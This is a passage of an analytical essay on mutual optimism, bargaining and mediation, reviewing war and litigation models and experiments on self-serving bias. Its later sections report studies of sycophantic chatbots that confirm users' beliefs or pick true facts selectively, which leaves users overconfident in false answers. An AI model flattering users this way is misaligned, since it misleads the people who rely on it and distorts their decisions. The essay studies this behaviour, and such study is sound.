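Fey and Ramsay answer the first route by arguing that the optimism is gone by the time the fighting starts. If only a strong rival would refuse the low offer, a refusal reveals that the rival is strong, and the proposer would now prefer to offer more. It fights only because the model doesn't allow a second offer. Slantchev and Tarar reply that this depends on having only two types of rival. In their three-type example, mentioned earlier, the rival has a 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25 chance of winning. Suppose these types have probabilities of 30%, 33% and 37%, and fighting costs each side 0.1. The proposer's best opening offer is 0.15, which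 only the weakest type accepts. After a refusal, the proposer thinks there is a 47% chance that it faces the strongest type. That chance would have to reach 56% before it preferred to offer 0.65 and be sure of peace. If it could make one more offer, it would offer 0.40 and risk war again.

The no-war result also fails if a side can gain even slightly by standing firm while its rival backs down. Slantchev and Tarar (2010) show this in the *Online Appendix for "Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War"*, where either side can still impose peace. Suppose, using invented numbers, that compared with settling, A gains 0.02 by standing firm if B gives in and loses 0.18 if B fights. By their formula, A does better by standing firm if it thinks the chance that B will fight is below 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.18) = 10%. If the true chance is 15%, a well-informed A settles. If a mediator convinces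 A that the chance is only 5%, A stands firm, and the probability of war rises from zero to 15%.

### When either side can start a war

Fey and Ramsay wanted to isolate mutual optimism from other causes of war, so they needed a setting where peace was guaranteed without such optimism. They never claimed that their assumptions described real crises. Their rejoinder, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), drops the disputed assumption and lets either side start a war alone.

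They first object that Slantchev and Tarar's model gives private information only to the side that receives the offer. That side knows its true chances, so only the proposer can be over-optimistic. They also find the definition of optimism circular. Slantchev and Tarar call the proposer optimistic when its belief that the rival is strong falls below the threshold for making the low offer, so the requirement that the proposer be optimistic for war to occur follows from the definition.

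They then show that the exact match between mutual optimism and war breaks down if the other side is even slightly uncertain. Under a standard restriction on how parties interpret unexpected offers, a weak rival must then sometimes refuse and fight as well. But the probability of such a refusal shrinks to zero along with the uncertainty, so Slantchev and Tarar's claim would still be very nearly right.

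Fey and Ramsay argue mainly from examples in which both sides have private information. In the first, two countries can keep an even split of the prize or fight over it. Each country is equally likely to be any of three types, and knows only its own. Type A can attack with a new weapon, such as poison gas. Type B can defend against that weapon, for example with gas masks, but cannot attack with it. Type C can do neither. The table gives each type's chance of winning against each opponent.

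| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Type B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Type C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

If war costs each side less than about 0.07, types A and B would both expect, based only on their average chances of winning, to do better by fighting than by keeping half. Yet in the only equilibrium, type A attacks and type B does not. A country's choice makes a difference only if its rival is not attacking, which means the rival is B or C. Against those two, type A wins 60% of the time on average and type B only 50%. Type B was optimistic only because of its advantage over A, which attacks whatever B chooses.

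As a result, mutual optimism is neither sufficient nor necessary for war in this example. Two countries of type B stay at peace even though both are optimistic. A country of type A goes to war with one of type C even though C is pessimistic.

The second example has no optimism. Types A and B win against type C with probability 0.65, and all other contests are even. If war costs between 0.05 and 0.15, no type expects to gain from fighting a rival picked at random. There is a peaceful equilibrium, but also one in which every country of type A or B attacks. Each reasons that a rival holding back must be type C and therefore worth attacking. In that equilibrium, war happens in eight cases out of nine.

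Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that when either side can start a war and the peace terms are fixed, mutual optimism is never necessary for war. If any type of either country is optimistic, that type would gain by attacking, so no equilibrium in which countries choose their actions without randomizing can be free of war. They compare this to an office shared by two students, where the light may often be on when both are in, but either could have switched it on alone.

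The result carries over to at least some bargaining models. In one of their models, each side is equally likely to be weak or strong, and one side makes a single offer. Suppose that a strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time, that two sides of the same type have even chances, and that fighting costs each side 0.05. Before learning anything about its rival, a strong side puts its chance of winning at 0.65 and a weak side at 0.35, so only two strong sides are mutually optimistic. But in equilibrium a strong side refuses every offer it receives, so it fights even a weak proposer, although their estimates add up to exactly 1.

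### Where the two camps part

The two camps agree on the mathematics but disagree about what counts as war by mutual optimism. Slantchev and Tarar call their opponents' mathematical logic "impeccable", and Fey and Ramsay accept that a rational proposer can gamble on a low offer and end up at war. But Fey and Ramsay do not call this war by mutual optimism, because they require both sides to prefer fighting to settling at the moment war begins. Slantchev and Tarar use the term to describe the beliefs the two sides bring to the negotiation, which cause war by leading them to take risks.

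In Fey and Ramsay's original model, either side can preserve peace alone, whereas Slantchev and Tarar argue that peace needs the consent of both. Slantchev and Tarar's view fits most disputes better, because someone who wants to avoid a trial or a war usually has to satisfy an opponent who is free to refuse.

A mediator does harm if its flattery makes a fight more likely, even if some flattered parties settle and some realistic ones fight. It therefore matters little here that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. The same is true of icy roads and car crashes, and icy roads still cause crashes. Fey and Ramsay's result about either side starting a war is rather worrying because it suggests that flattering one side could be enough to cause a war.

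Their argument does, however, correct the simple calculation of the bargaining range. Adding the two sides' private estimates can overstate the danger, because rational parties may learn from each other's behavior before they fight. How much they learn depends on whether a rival's firmness could be a bluff and how well they reason about that possibility.

### Parties who do not draw the inference

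If Alice and Bob skipped the inference, they would play whenever both had rolled a 4 or higher, which happens one time in four. Neither would gain an advantage on average, and both would pay the fee.

*A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) examines people who make this sort of mistake. A "naive" party knows how strong its rivals tend to be and how often it would win. Unlike a "sophisticated" party, it does not connect the two, so it overlooks that the rivals it can beat are not worth beating.

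In the paper's simplest model, each of two players is equally likely to be rich or poor, and knows only its own wealth. The winner of a war takes everything both players own, minus the cost of the war, and the loser gets nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rich player owns 100, a poor one owns nothing, and the war costs the winner 40. Suppose also that a rich player beats a poor one 80% of the time, and that players of equal wealth have even chances.

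- Against another poor player, it wins half the time, but there is nothing to take, and winning costs it 40.
- Against a rich player, it would gain 60 by winning, but it wins only 20% of the time.

A sophisticated poor player calculates the expected value of war as ½ × 0.5 × (−40) + ½ × 0.2 × 60 = −4, so it prefers peace, which is worth zero. A naive poor player multiplies its average chance of winning, 0.35, by the average value of a victory, 10, and gets +3.5, so it prefers war.

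The paper proves that naive parties always expect more from war than sophisticated ones, as long as stronger parties are more likely to win and are also more valuable to defeat. The gap grows with naivety. This differs from ordinary overconfidence, because a naive party correctly estimates its average chance of winning and makes the mistake even without a flattering adviser. The paper does not show that national leaders think this way, and it notes that their beliefs are hard to observe. Its support is indirect. The same mistake can explain why bidders in auctions pay too much, since they forget that winning means everyone else thought the object was worth less.

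A mediator's flattery would be more dangerous to a naive party than to a sophisticated one, because a naive party would not recognize a rival's refusal to settle as evidence that its own case is weaker than the mediator said. A sophisticated party may still draw that inference.

### Parties who miss bad news

Fey and Ramsay also show that their no-war result holds even if the parties make certain mistakes in reasoning. For example, a leader's staff might report all the good news and keep quiet about the bad. A perfectly rational leader would infer from their silence that the news was bad, but a busy or wishful one might go on thinking it could be either good or bad. Fey and Ramsay's second theorem establishes that two leaders who make this mistake still would not go to war in the original model, where either can choose a settlement.

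The theorem replaces perfect reasoning with two weaker conditions. A party must never rule out the truth, and any two sets of possibilities it could be left with in different situations must either have nothing in common or fit one inside the other. A leader who misses bad news meets both conditions. This leader considers only the good possibility after good news and both possibilities after hearing nothing, so the first set fits inside the second. The leader's beliefs are vaguer than they should be, but the average over the wider set is still accurate, and the proof still works. Unlike the naive players above, these leaders also understand what their rival's willingness to fight implies.

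War becomes possible if either condition fails. In the simpler case, a party rules out the truth. A country that is bound to lose may be sure it will win, and reasoning about its rival's motives will not correct the error.

Fey and Ramsay's example of the other failure is more surprising because the party never believes anything false. It can be recast as a lawsuit that one of three judges will hear. The plaintiff would win before Judge Young and lose before Judge Xavier or Judge Zane. Young has a 3/7 chance of hearing the case and the others have a 2/7 chance each, so the plaintiff's true chance of winning is 3/7, or about 0.43. Suppose the plaintiff receives the following information.

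| Judge who will hear the case | What the plaintiff learns | Plaintiff's estimate of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Young | It will be Young | 1.00 |
| Xavier | It will not be Zane | 0.60 |
| Zane | It will not be Xavier | 0.60 |

Everything in the middle column is true, but a plaintiff that takes it at face value always puts its chances at 0.60 or higher, even though it will lose in two of the three rows. The defendant, who knows only the odds, puts its own chances at 4/7, or about 0.57. The two estimates add up to at least 1.17. If a trial costs each side 0.05 of the amount at stake and the alternative is an even split, both prefer the trial, whoever the judge is. A more careful plaintiff would have realized that hearing only that Zane was out meant it had drawn Xavier, because it would have been told outright if the judge were Young.

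Fey and Ramsay do not discuss mediators, but this example gives a rough idea of which kinds of flattery are most dangerous. Suppose a mediator tells the plaintiff when the judge is Young and otherwise says nothing, and the plaintiff infers nothing from the silence. The plaintiff's estimate without news is 0.43, so it prefers the even split, and the no-war result holds. A mediator who always finds something encouraging and true to say can produce the beliefs in the table, which lead to a trial. A mediator who says the judge will be Young when it will be Xavier makes the plaintiff rule out the actual judge.

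In this model, withholding bad news does less harm than supplying good news in every situation. This conclusion depends on letting either side choose the settlement. If the plaintiff needed the defendant to accept its offer, even withholding bad news could leave the plaintiff overconfident enough to ask for too much.

### Parties who start from different beliefs

The argument so far assumes a common prior, so the parties disagree only because they have seen different information. People may also disagree because they started out with different views. Alastair Smith and Allan Stam explored a bargaining model with different starting views in *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004). According to Fey and Ramsay, they showed that war is one possible result.

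Fey and Ramsay show that any game between parties who share a prior but process information badly can be converted into one between perfectly rational parties with different priors and the same incentives. The reverse is also possible, so the limits on bad reasoning in their second theorem correspond to limits on how far priors may differ. Some differences in priors preserve the no-war result, and others allow war.

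The dice game can illustrate this with one change. Suppose a coin toss settles any tie, with the winner gaining 1 and the loser losing 1. A mediator has privately convinced Alice that the coin favors her by 60 to 40, and has told Bob the same about himself. Alice still declines with a 4 or a 5, for the same reasons as before. But if she and Bob both have a 6, she now expects to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is more than the fee. Bob expects the same, so when both roll a 6, they can play, each expecting to profit from the other.

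Further reasoning about the dice won't stop them, because Alice already knows that Bob has a 6 and has allowed for it. Even if she learned that he also thought the coin favored him, she could conclude that he was wrong, as long as she trusted her own source. His confidence would be evidence against hers only if she thought he might know something about the coin that she didn't.

This suggests how flattery could keep the reassuring theorem from applying. A party that takes the mediator's assurance at face value behaves as though it had started with a different prior or ruled out being weak. The theorem does not cover all such parties, even if they otherwise reason perfectly. The theorem may still apply if a party instead treats the assurance as evidence and knows how likely the mediator is to offer such an assurance when it is true and when it is false.

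Different priors do not always prevent a deal. In *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003), Yildiz models negotiators who never settle who is right about their bargaining power, and shows that they still reach a deal immediately if their optimism will last long enough.

Parties are less likely to see through their own optimism when each expects its rival to change its mind, as in *Waiting to Persuade* (2004). Alice and Bob learned from each other's willingness to play, but the negotiators in that model see a rival's firmness as a mistake that time will correct. A mediator who assures each side that its case is strong, and that the other side will eventually realize it, encourages both to wait.

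## What changes if the parties know that the mediator flatters?

A party may not be fooled if it treats the mediator's assurance as evidence and knows how freely the mediator gives it. If the mediator always overstates a party's chances by the same amount, the party can subtract that amount.

### Subtracting the tilt

In the earlier example, two rivals each put their chance of winning at 0.55, with costs of 0.1 each, and they lose their deal if the mediator raises both estimates by 0.06. If both know that the mediator adds 0.06, they subtract it, and the bargaining range is 0.10 wide again.

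The correction works only if the parties know the size of the tilt, the tilt is roughly the same each time, and both sides correct for it. The parties can more easily learn that a mediator flatters than by how much. If each party corrects only a fraction d of a tilt b, each estimate stays too high by (1 − d) × b, and the bargaining range is narrower by twice that amount. The table applies this to the same two rivals when the mediator gives each a tilt of 0.10.

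| Share of the tilt that each side corrects | Each side's final estimate | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | no deal, 0.10 short |
| 40% | 0.61 | no deal, 0.02 short |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.575 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.10 |

To reach a bargain, these two parties have to correct for at least half of the tilt that the mediator's flattery introduces. If their bargaining range had been only 0.02 wide before the flattery, they would have to correct for 90% of the tilt.

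A tilt that varies is harder to remove. Suppose it is 0.04 in half of all private sessions and 0.16 in the other half, and a party can't tell which it got. Each party subtracts the average, 0.10, which leaves its estimate either 0.06 too high or 0.06 too low. If the tilts in the two sessions are independent, both estimates are too high in a quarter of disputes. The parties' excess optimism then grows by 0.12, which is more than the bargaining range can absorb, so they lose those deals even though their estimates are right on average.

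If only A corrects for a tilt of 0.06, the effect is the same as flattering B alone. A deal is still possible, but the midpoint of the range of acceptable deals falls from 0.50 to 0.47, so A gets worse terms because it corrected for the flattery and B did not.

A party may also correct its own estimate but doubt that its rival has done the same. Suppose the tilt is 0.12 and both sides remove all of it, so the full range of 0.10 is available. But A thinks B still believes the flattery, and so expects B to put its own chances at 0.67 and demand at least 0.57. A needs 0.45 for itself. Together these shares come to 1.02, which is more than the whole, so A concludes that no deal is possible and may not make an offer.

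### The loss of credible bad news

Even if the parties discount the flattery perfectly, they are only back where they would have been without a mediator, and some parties cannot settle without one. Two rivals who each put their chances of winning at 0.65 and would each lose 0.1 by fighting are 0.10 short of a deal. A mediator who had studied the dispute might persuade each to come down to 0.55, which would open a bargaining range of 0.10. A mediator that tells every party it is strong cannot do this. Its message is the same whether a party's case is good or bad, so a party that knows this learns nothing from it and stays at 0.65.

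In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti model a mediator who uses private sessions to help each party reassess its bargaining position and gradually discover the costs and benefits of settling. A mediator who flatters both sides gives up this work.

A mediator that often flatters can be worse than one that always does, even if the parties know exactly how often it flatters. In the earlier example, the proposer, A, makes the safe offer of 0.6 if it thinks its rival, B, is at least 60% likely to be strong, and otherwise gambles on 0.3. A initially puts that likelihood at 65%, which is accurate.

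Suppose the mediator knows how strong B is. If B is weak, the mediator truthfully tells A that B will yield. If B is strong, the mediator sometimes tells A the same thing and otherwise tells the truth.

| How often it says "B will yield" when B is strong | Chance that B is strong, once A has heard this | A's offer on hearing it | Overall chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | low | 0% |
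| 50% | 48% | low | 33% |
| 80% | just under 60% | low | 52% |
| 90% | 63% | safe | 0% |
| Always | 65% | safe | 0% |

In the 80% row, A reasons perfectly. It knows the message is often false, but the message still carries a little information, enough to change a close decision. In the last two rows, A rightly ignores the mediator and there is no fight.

When this mediator admits that B is strong, A can believe it completely, because a flatterer has no reason to make that up. Bad news from a friendly source can therefore be very persuasive, if the source sometimes delivers it.

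### Why a party believes its ally

Kydd (2002), in *Which Side Are You On?*, built a theory of mediation on this idea. In the model, one party is content with the status quo but does not know whether its rival would fight to change it. A mediator has a hint about the rival's resolve and can share it before the party makes its offer. Larger demands by the party raise the chance of war.

A neutral mediator who only wants peace has trouble being believed. In one of Kydd's numerical illustrations, the party holds 0.6 of the prize, would win a war with probability 0.4 and would lose 0.3 by fighting. It thinks the rival is as likely to accept the status quo as to fight over it. The mediator gets a hint about which the rival will do, and the hint is right 60% of the time. Suppose the hint is that the rival will not fight, and the party believes whatever the mediator reports. By Kydd's formulas,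 if the mediator reports the hint honestly, the party demands 0.50 and the chance of war is 20%. If the mediator instead says that the rival will fight, the party demands about 0.42 and the chance of war falls to 3%. The mediator would therefore say that the rival will fight whatever the hint was. The party knows this, so it ignores the warning even when it is true.

An ally of the party is more believable. It would like the party to get more, so it would encourage a larger demand if it thought the rival would accept one. If it urges restraint instead, the party has reason to listen. A mediator that is too biased loses this credibility, because it would encourage a large demand even when the party, knowing the same facts, would hold back. With the numbers above, if war would also cost the mediator 0.3, it is credible only if it values each extra bit of the party's share between 0.78 and 1.38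 times as much as the party does.

A mediator that flatters each side in private can look like an ally of both, though Kydd says that no mediator can be aligned with both parties in a single dispute, since their interests conflict. An ally in Kydd's model cares how the dispute turns out and loses something if there is a war, while a mediator that only wants to please the listener does neither. In Kydd's formulas, both limits on useful bias fall to zero when the mediator loses nothing from war, so any leaning toward the listener is too much. Such a mediator always reports that the rival will yield, whatever the facts are, so it fails for the same reason as the neutral peacemaker, which always reports that the rival will fight.

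Two cases illustrate the theory. In 1982, the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, tried to convince Argentina's leaders that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Haig aimed to be impartial but sympathized with the British. When his envoy delivered the warning, General Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Slobodan Milosevic to accept a deal over Kosovo, and Russian sources said they had told him to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. Kydd attributes the Russians' success to their known sympathy for Serbia. But NATO had been bombing Serbia for months, so Milosevic had another reason to believe the warning.

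Even honest advice can cause a war if it encourages a cautious party. Suppose the party in the same model is worried enough to concede whatever the toughest rival would want, so there is no risk of war. A credible report that the rival looks weak leads the party to demand slightly more. With one set of values, honest mediation raises the chance of war from zero to about 3%. If a flatterer gave the same encouraging report every time and the party took it for honest advice, the chance would be about 8%.

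Kydd suggests that a mediator might stay honest to protect its reputation, but notes that its advice can be hard to check. If a party makes a low demand and avoids war, nobody learns whether the rival would have accepted a higher one. Flattery is easier to detect, because a party that expects its rival to yield finds out it was wrong when the rival refuses. That discovery helps the mediator's later users more than the party that relied on the advice. Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* studies mediators who try to convince each side that the other is trustworthy, and finds that wanting to be known as honest can offset a limited amount of bias.

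### A go-between with nothing of its own to add

Kydd's mediator starts with some information about the rival. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) study a mediator that must get all its information from the parties.

In their example, country 1 makes a single offer to country 2. Fighting would cost country 1 a known 0.1 and country 2 either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. Country 1 does best to gamble on a low offer, which leads to war half the time. A mediator could ask country 2 what its costs are. If country 2 expects the mediator to pass the answer on, it will claim low costs to get a better offer. If the mediator never passes the answer on, country 2 can be truthful, but country 1 learns nothing. Either way, the chance of war stays at one half.

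Fey and Ramsay prove that this holds for mediators with any bias and any pattern of private and public messages, as long as the parties are uncertain about each other's costs and either can reject a settlement. Such a mediator achieves nothing that the parties could not achieve by talking directly. A known flatterer is an extreme case, because it passes on nothing it learns. It tells each party that the rival will yield, so a party's admission of weakness would not change what the rival hears. The admission would therefore be safe, but it would not help produce a settlement.

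Mediators with independent information can do more. In 1990, Robert Gates met the leaders of India and Pakistan and shared findings from American intelligence and war games. He told both that neither would gain from a war, which is the opposite of flattery.

Statistical evidence supports this. Fey and Ramsay reanalyzed efforts to manage disputes between 1937 and 1985 and found no effect from mediation when the mediator only passed on information and had no independent source of it. They also report results from Savun (2008), who measured mediators' information by their diplomatic missions, trade and alliances with the countries in dispute. The predicted chance of success was 1.4% for mediators with no information by this measure, 6% with a low level, 18% with a medium level and 40% with a high level. These ties can also give a mediator leverage, so information may not explain the whole difference.

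Whether a mediator has to take sides is less clear. According to Fey and Ramsay, Rauchhaus (2006) defined bias differently from Kydd and showed that an impartial mediator with independent information can also help under some conditions. Rauchhaus is also one of several researchers who have found that mediation can make settlements more likely.

Fey and Ramsay describe a laboratory study by Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2003) in which 212 students negotiated a simulated border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Mediators who could only relay messages and act as a sounding board made agreement more likely, which one would not expect from the theorem, but they did not improve the negotiators' payoffs and may have lowered them. Mediators who could offer rewards and threaten punishments improved the negotiators' payoffs.

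An AI mediator probably has little information about how much a party minds losing, unless the party tells it. It may have a good deal of information about the law or how similar disputes ended, which it could use to correct both sides' estimates. If it tells both sides that they are strong, it wastes that information.

### What an ideal mediator would keep to itself

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, are more hopeful than Fey and Ramsay about mediators with no information of their own. They attribute the difference to the parties being unsure of each other's strength, which affects both sides' prospects in a fight, rather than each other's costs, as in Fey and Ramsay's model. The mediator can then prevent some wars by keeping a strong party unsure whether its rival is weak.

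This example uses invented numbers, but its solution follows from their model. Half of all parties are strong and half are weak, and war reduces the value of the prize from 1 to 0.8. If a strong party fights a weak one, the strong party expects 0.64 and the weak party expects 0.16. Two parties of the same type expect 0.40 each. Without further information about its opponent, a strong party expects 0.52 from fighting, so it would refuse an even split. The mediator privately asks each party how strong it is and then responds as follows.

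| What the parties report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | proposes an even split |
| One strong, one weak | gives the strong party 0.64 in 69% of cases and otherwise proposes an even split |
| Both strong | proposes an even split in 43% of cases and otherwise quits, and they fight |

War breaks out in about 14% of disputes. When the mediator proposes an even split to a strong party, that party thinks there is a 42% chance that its rival is weak. Fighting is then worth 0.42 × 0.64 + 0.58 × 0.40 = 0.50, so the party is just willing to accept the split. If it knew that its rival was weak, it would hold out for 0.64.

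The mediator's threat to quit keeps the parties honest about their strength. A weak party that claims to be strong may get a better offer, but if its rival is strong too, it risks a war that it will probably lose. In this example, a weak party can expect about 0.45 whether it tells the truth or exaggerates. If the mediator never quit, it could expect about 0.55 from exaggerating.

A flattering mediator would fail on both counts. It would tell a strong party that its rival was weak, which is the one thing the ideal mediator conceals. If the party gave this any weight, its 42% would rise and it would refuse the even split. A mediator that wants to please would also find it hard to walk out. Hörner and colleagues accept that a mediator that cannot commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks.

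### When firmness stops counting as evidence

If the parties know that the mediator flatters, they can also attribute each other's behavior to flattery. Alice and Bob avoided a bad bet because each took the other's willingness to play as a sign of a high roll. If Alice thought someone had talked Bob into playing, she would learn much less about his roll from his willingness.

Slantchev and Tarar describe this logic for irrational optimism. A leader who is sure of his own superiority, and thinks his opponent cannot see it, will not change his mind when he sees that she is ready to fight. He may even want to fight to teach her a lesson. If she is just as sure of herself, his readiness to fight will not change her mind either.

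Suppose A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is strong. As before, a strong B would beat A with probability 0.7 and a weak B with probability 0.4, and fighting costs each side 0.1. B turns down a low offer and insists on 0.6. A can concede, which leaves it 0.4, or fight, which is worth 0.2 against a strong B and 0.5 against a weak one. Conceding is better if A thinks the chance that B is strong is above one third.

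A's response to B's firmness depends on how A explains it. A strong B would always insist. If A thinks only 20% of weak rivals would bluff by insisting, the chance that B is strong rises from 25% to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2), or about 63%, and A concedes. If A thinks the mediator has flattered B, it may expect 80% of weak rivals to insist. The chance then rises only to about 29%, and A fights.

B may really be strong, and the mediator may have told it only the truth. A's suspicion is enough to cause the war, even if both sides have corrected their own estimates perfectly.

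If A could keep making low offers instead of fighting, it might still learn, but more slowly. If only 20% of weak rivals would refuse each offer, one refusal raises A's estimate of the chance that its rival is strong above one third. A needs two refusals if 80% would refuse, and eight if 95% would. These counts assume that each refusal is independent evidence. A rival that believes the mediator's flattery is likely to refuse for the same reason every time, so A would learn even more slowly.

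A should not dismiss a flattered rival's threats altogether, because a rival persuaded that it will win is not bluffing and may well fight. A can then infer little about B's strength from its firmness, but a lot about whether B will accept a low offer. If A had initially put the chance that B was strong at 40%, it would have conceded in either case, and any flattery B had received would have got it better terms.

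### Do people make the correction?

People can discount a biased source only if they notice the bias, which is hard if everything the source tells them is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) model a user who tells a chatbot what they currently believe. The chatbot replies with examples that would be typical if the belief were correct. The user updates by the rules of probability but treats the examples as a fair sample.

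Suppose many plaintiffs each think there is a 60% chance that their case is strong. In the model, 60% of them tell the chatbot that their case is strong and 40% that it is weak, and each hears examples that fit what they said. Their average estimate stays at 60%, because the examples contain no new information about the cases. But each plaintiff grows more certain, and in the long run 60% become convinced that their case is strong and 40% that it is weak, whatever the truth. Unlike a mediator that tells everyone they are strong, this chatbot would also confirm a pessimist's fears. Two rivals who both started out confident would become more confident.

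Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people recruited online. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After each of the first two rounds, an AI agent built on GPT-5.1 showed them another set of numbers that fit the rule. The agent's instructions differed between groups.

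| How the agent chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group, whose agent was told to praise and agree with them, found the rule 11.8% of the time. People who used the model without special instructions did about as badly as those whose model was told to confirm their guesses, and they grew more confident though they were mostly wrong. The difference in success between confirming and contradicting examples was small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in confidence was large. The task was short, abstract and low-stakes. No group was warned about biased examples, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a warning would have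 helped.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studied warnings using simulated users. Each user exchanged messages with a chatbot for 100 rounds about a question with two possible answers. In some rounds the chatbot reported a randomly chosen true fact, and in the others it made whatever claim best supported the user's latest opinion, true or not. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

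Users who took the chatbot for impartial were more likely to become certain of the falsehood the more sycophantic it was. When every reply was sycophantic, half of them did. Informed users knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and tried to work out how often this one did so. They became certain of the falsehood much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the risk fell because they quickly noticed the pattern and stopped relying on the chatbot. Similarly, the proposer ignored a mediator that nearly always flattered but listened to one that flattered 80% of the time. Chandra and colleagues compare their result to Bayesian persuasion, in which a prosecutor can get more convictions even from a judge who knows the prosecutor's strategy.

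Limiting the chatbot to true facts reduced the danger to uninformed users but did not remove it. Informed users did worse with a chatbot that selected true facts than with one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect. A mediator that told a party only the true strengths of its case could therefore be harder to discount than one that invented strengths.

Real people are unlikely to do better than these ideal reasoners. Chandra and colleagues cite research in which some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became more skeptical, while others accepted or liked it. Their simulations count only users who become nearly certain, but a negotiation can fail over much smaller errors.

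## Does over-optimism prevent settlements in experiments and in court?

People in a lawsuit tend to overrate their own side even when nobody flatters them. Researchers have measured this over-optimism in the laboratory and in real cases, and some have tested whether correcting it produces more settlements.

### One accident, two predictions

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer ran the best-known experiments from 1993 to 1997. Pairs of people bargained over the same injury case, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One participant played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the procedure.

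- Before bargaining, each participant says what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and guesses what a judge with the same file awarded. A guess within $5,000 earns a $1 bonus.
- The pair then has 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes, both submit a figure. If the figures overlap, they settle at the midpoint. If not, each is $5,000 poorer in legal fees and they try again.
- If the sixth round also fails, the judge's award applies, and each side has spent $25,000 on fees.

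Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money. The judge had awarded $30,560, which the participants did not know.

The plaintiff and defendant in each pair knew they had the same file, so neither could suppose the other had seen better evidence. Yet *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs predicted an award almost twice as large, on average, as defendants did. Psychologists call this a self-serving bias. Pairs whose predictions were far apart were much more likely to end up in a costly dispute.

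That correlation might instead arise because stubborn people both make extreme predictions and bargain hard, in which case the predictions would not be what prevented the deals. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) tested this by changing when participants learned their roles. Some knew their role from the start, while others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the file and made their predictions. Stubborn people were equally likely to be in either group.

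The participants who learned their role late showed no self-serving bias, and they settled more successfully. Autor adds that after accounting for differences in the pairs' perceptions, when participants learned their role no longer seemed to affect settlement. This suggests that knowing one's role early reduces settlements by distorting how one reads the evidence. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. If they are right, a mediator's flattery might do the most damage early, while a party is still weighing the evidence.

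The bias affects views of fairness as well as predictions, so a pair may fail to settle because each side finds the other's offer insulting, even when accepting would make that side more money. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had earlier found that negotiators facing a costly strike judged fairness in their own side's favour. A field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania found a similar bias and linked it to impasse. That study relied on a survey, and Autor notes that respondents could have answered strategically and that a third factor could explain the link.

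Optimism does not always prevent agreement. In two other negotiation studies, optimistic negotiators reached more profitable settlements than accurate or pessimistic ones and were no more likely to reach an impasse. Bar-Gill's model would predict this for mild optimism when there is plenty of room for a deal. The rules for deciding a dispute also affect whether people settle. In a laboratory dispute over a will, participants were about equally overconfident whether the court had to give the whole estate to one side or could divide it, but impasses were more common when the winner took everything.

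### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

In their 1997 experiment, Babcock and colleagues tried to remove the bias. They gave the same case to 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grade in a negotiation class. Half the pairs read the file, made their predictions and negotiated. In the other half, each participant first read a note saying that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. The note asked them to list those weaknesses.

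| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's, on average | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average rounds taken (failures counted as seven) | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Nine of the pairs that did not do the exercise failed to settle, compared with only one of the pairs that did. Among the pairs who made lists, the defendant was about as likely as the plaintiff to predict the higher award.

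Across both groups, the gap between predictions averaged $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not. The fees help explain why a gap of $41,800 is so harmful. A pair that goes all the way to the judge pays $50,000 in fees, so at the start both sides can still gain by settling despite a gap of that size. After one failed round, settling saves only $40,000, and no deal is better for both sides than the award each expects from the judge. By the sixth round they have no fees left to save, so any gap prevents a deal. This arithmetic treats the average as a typical pair and assumes that the participants cared only about money.

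Listing weaknesses is close to the opposite of flattery, because it makes a party consider evidence it would otherwise neglect, while a flattering mediator gives it more of the evidence it already favors. But we cannot estimate from the experiment how many settlements flattery would prevent. The parties in the comparison group, who had no mediator, already disagreed by more than $20,000. Flattery might widen that gap a good deal, or only a little because the parties had already persuaded themselves.

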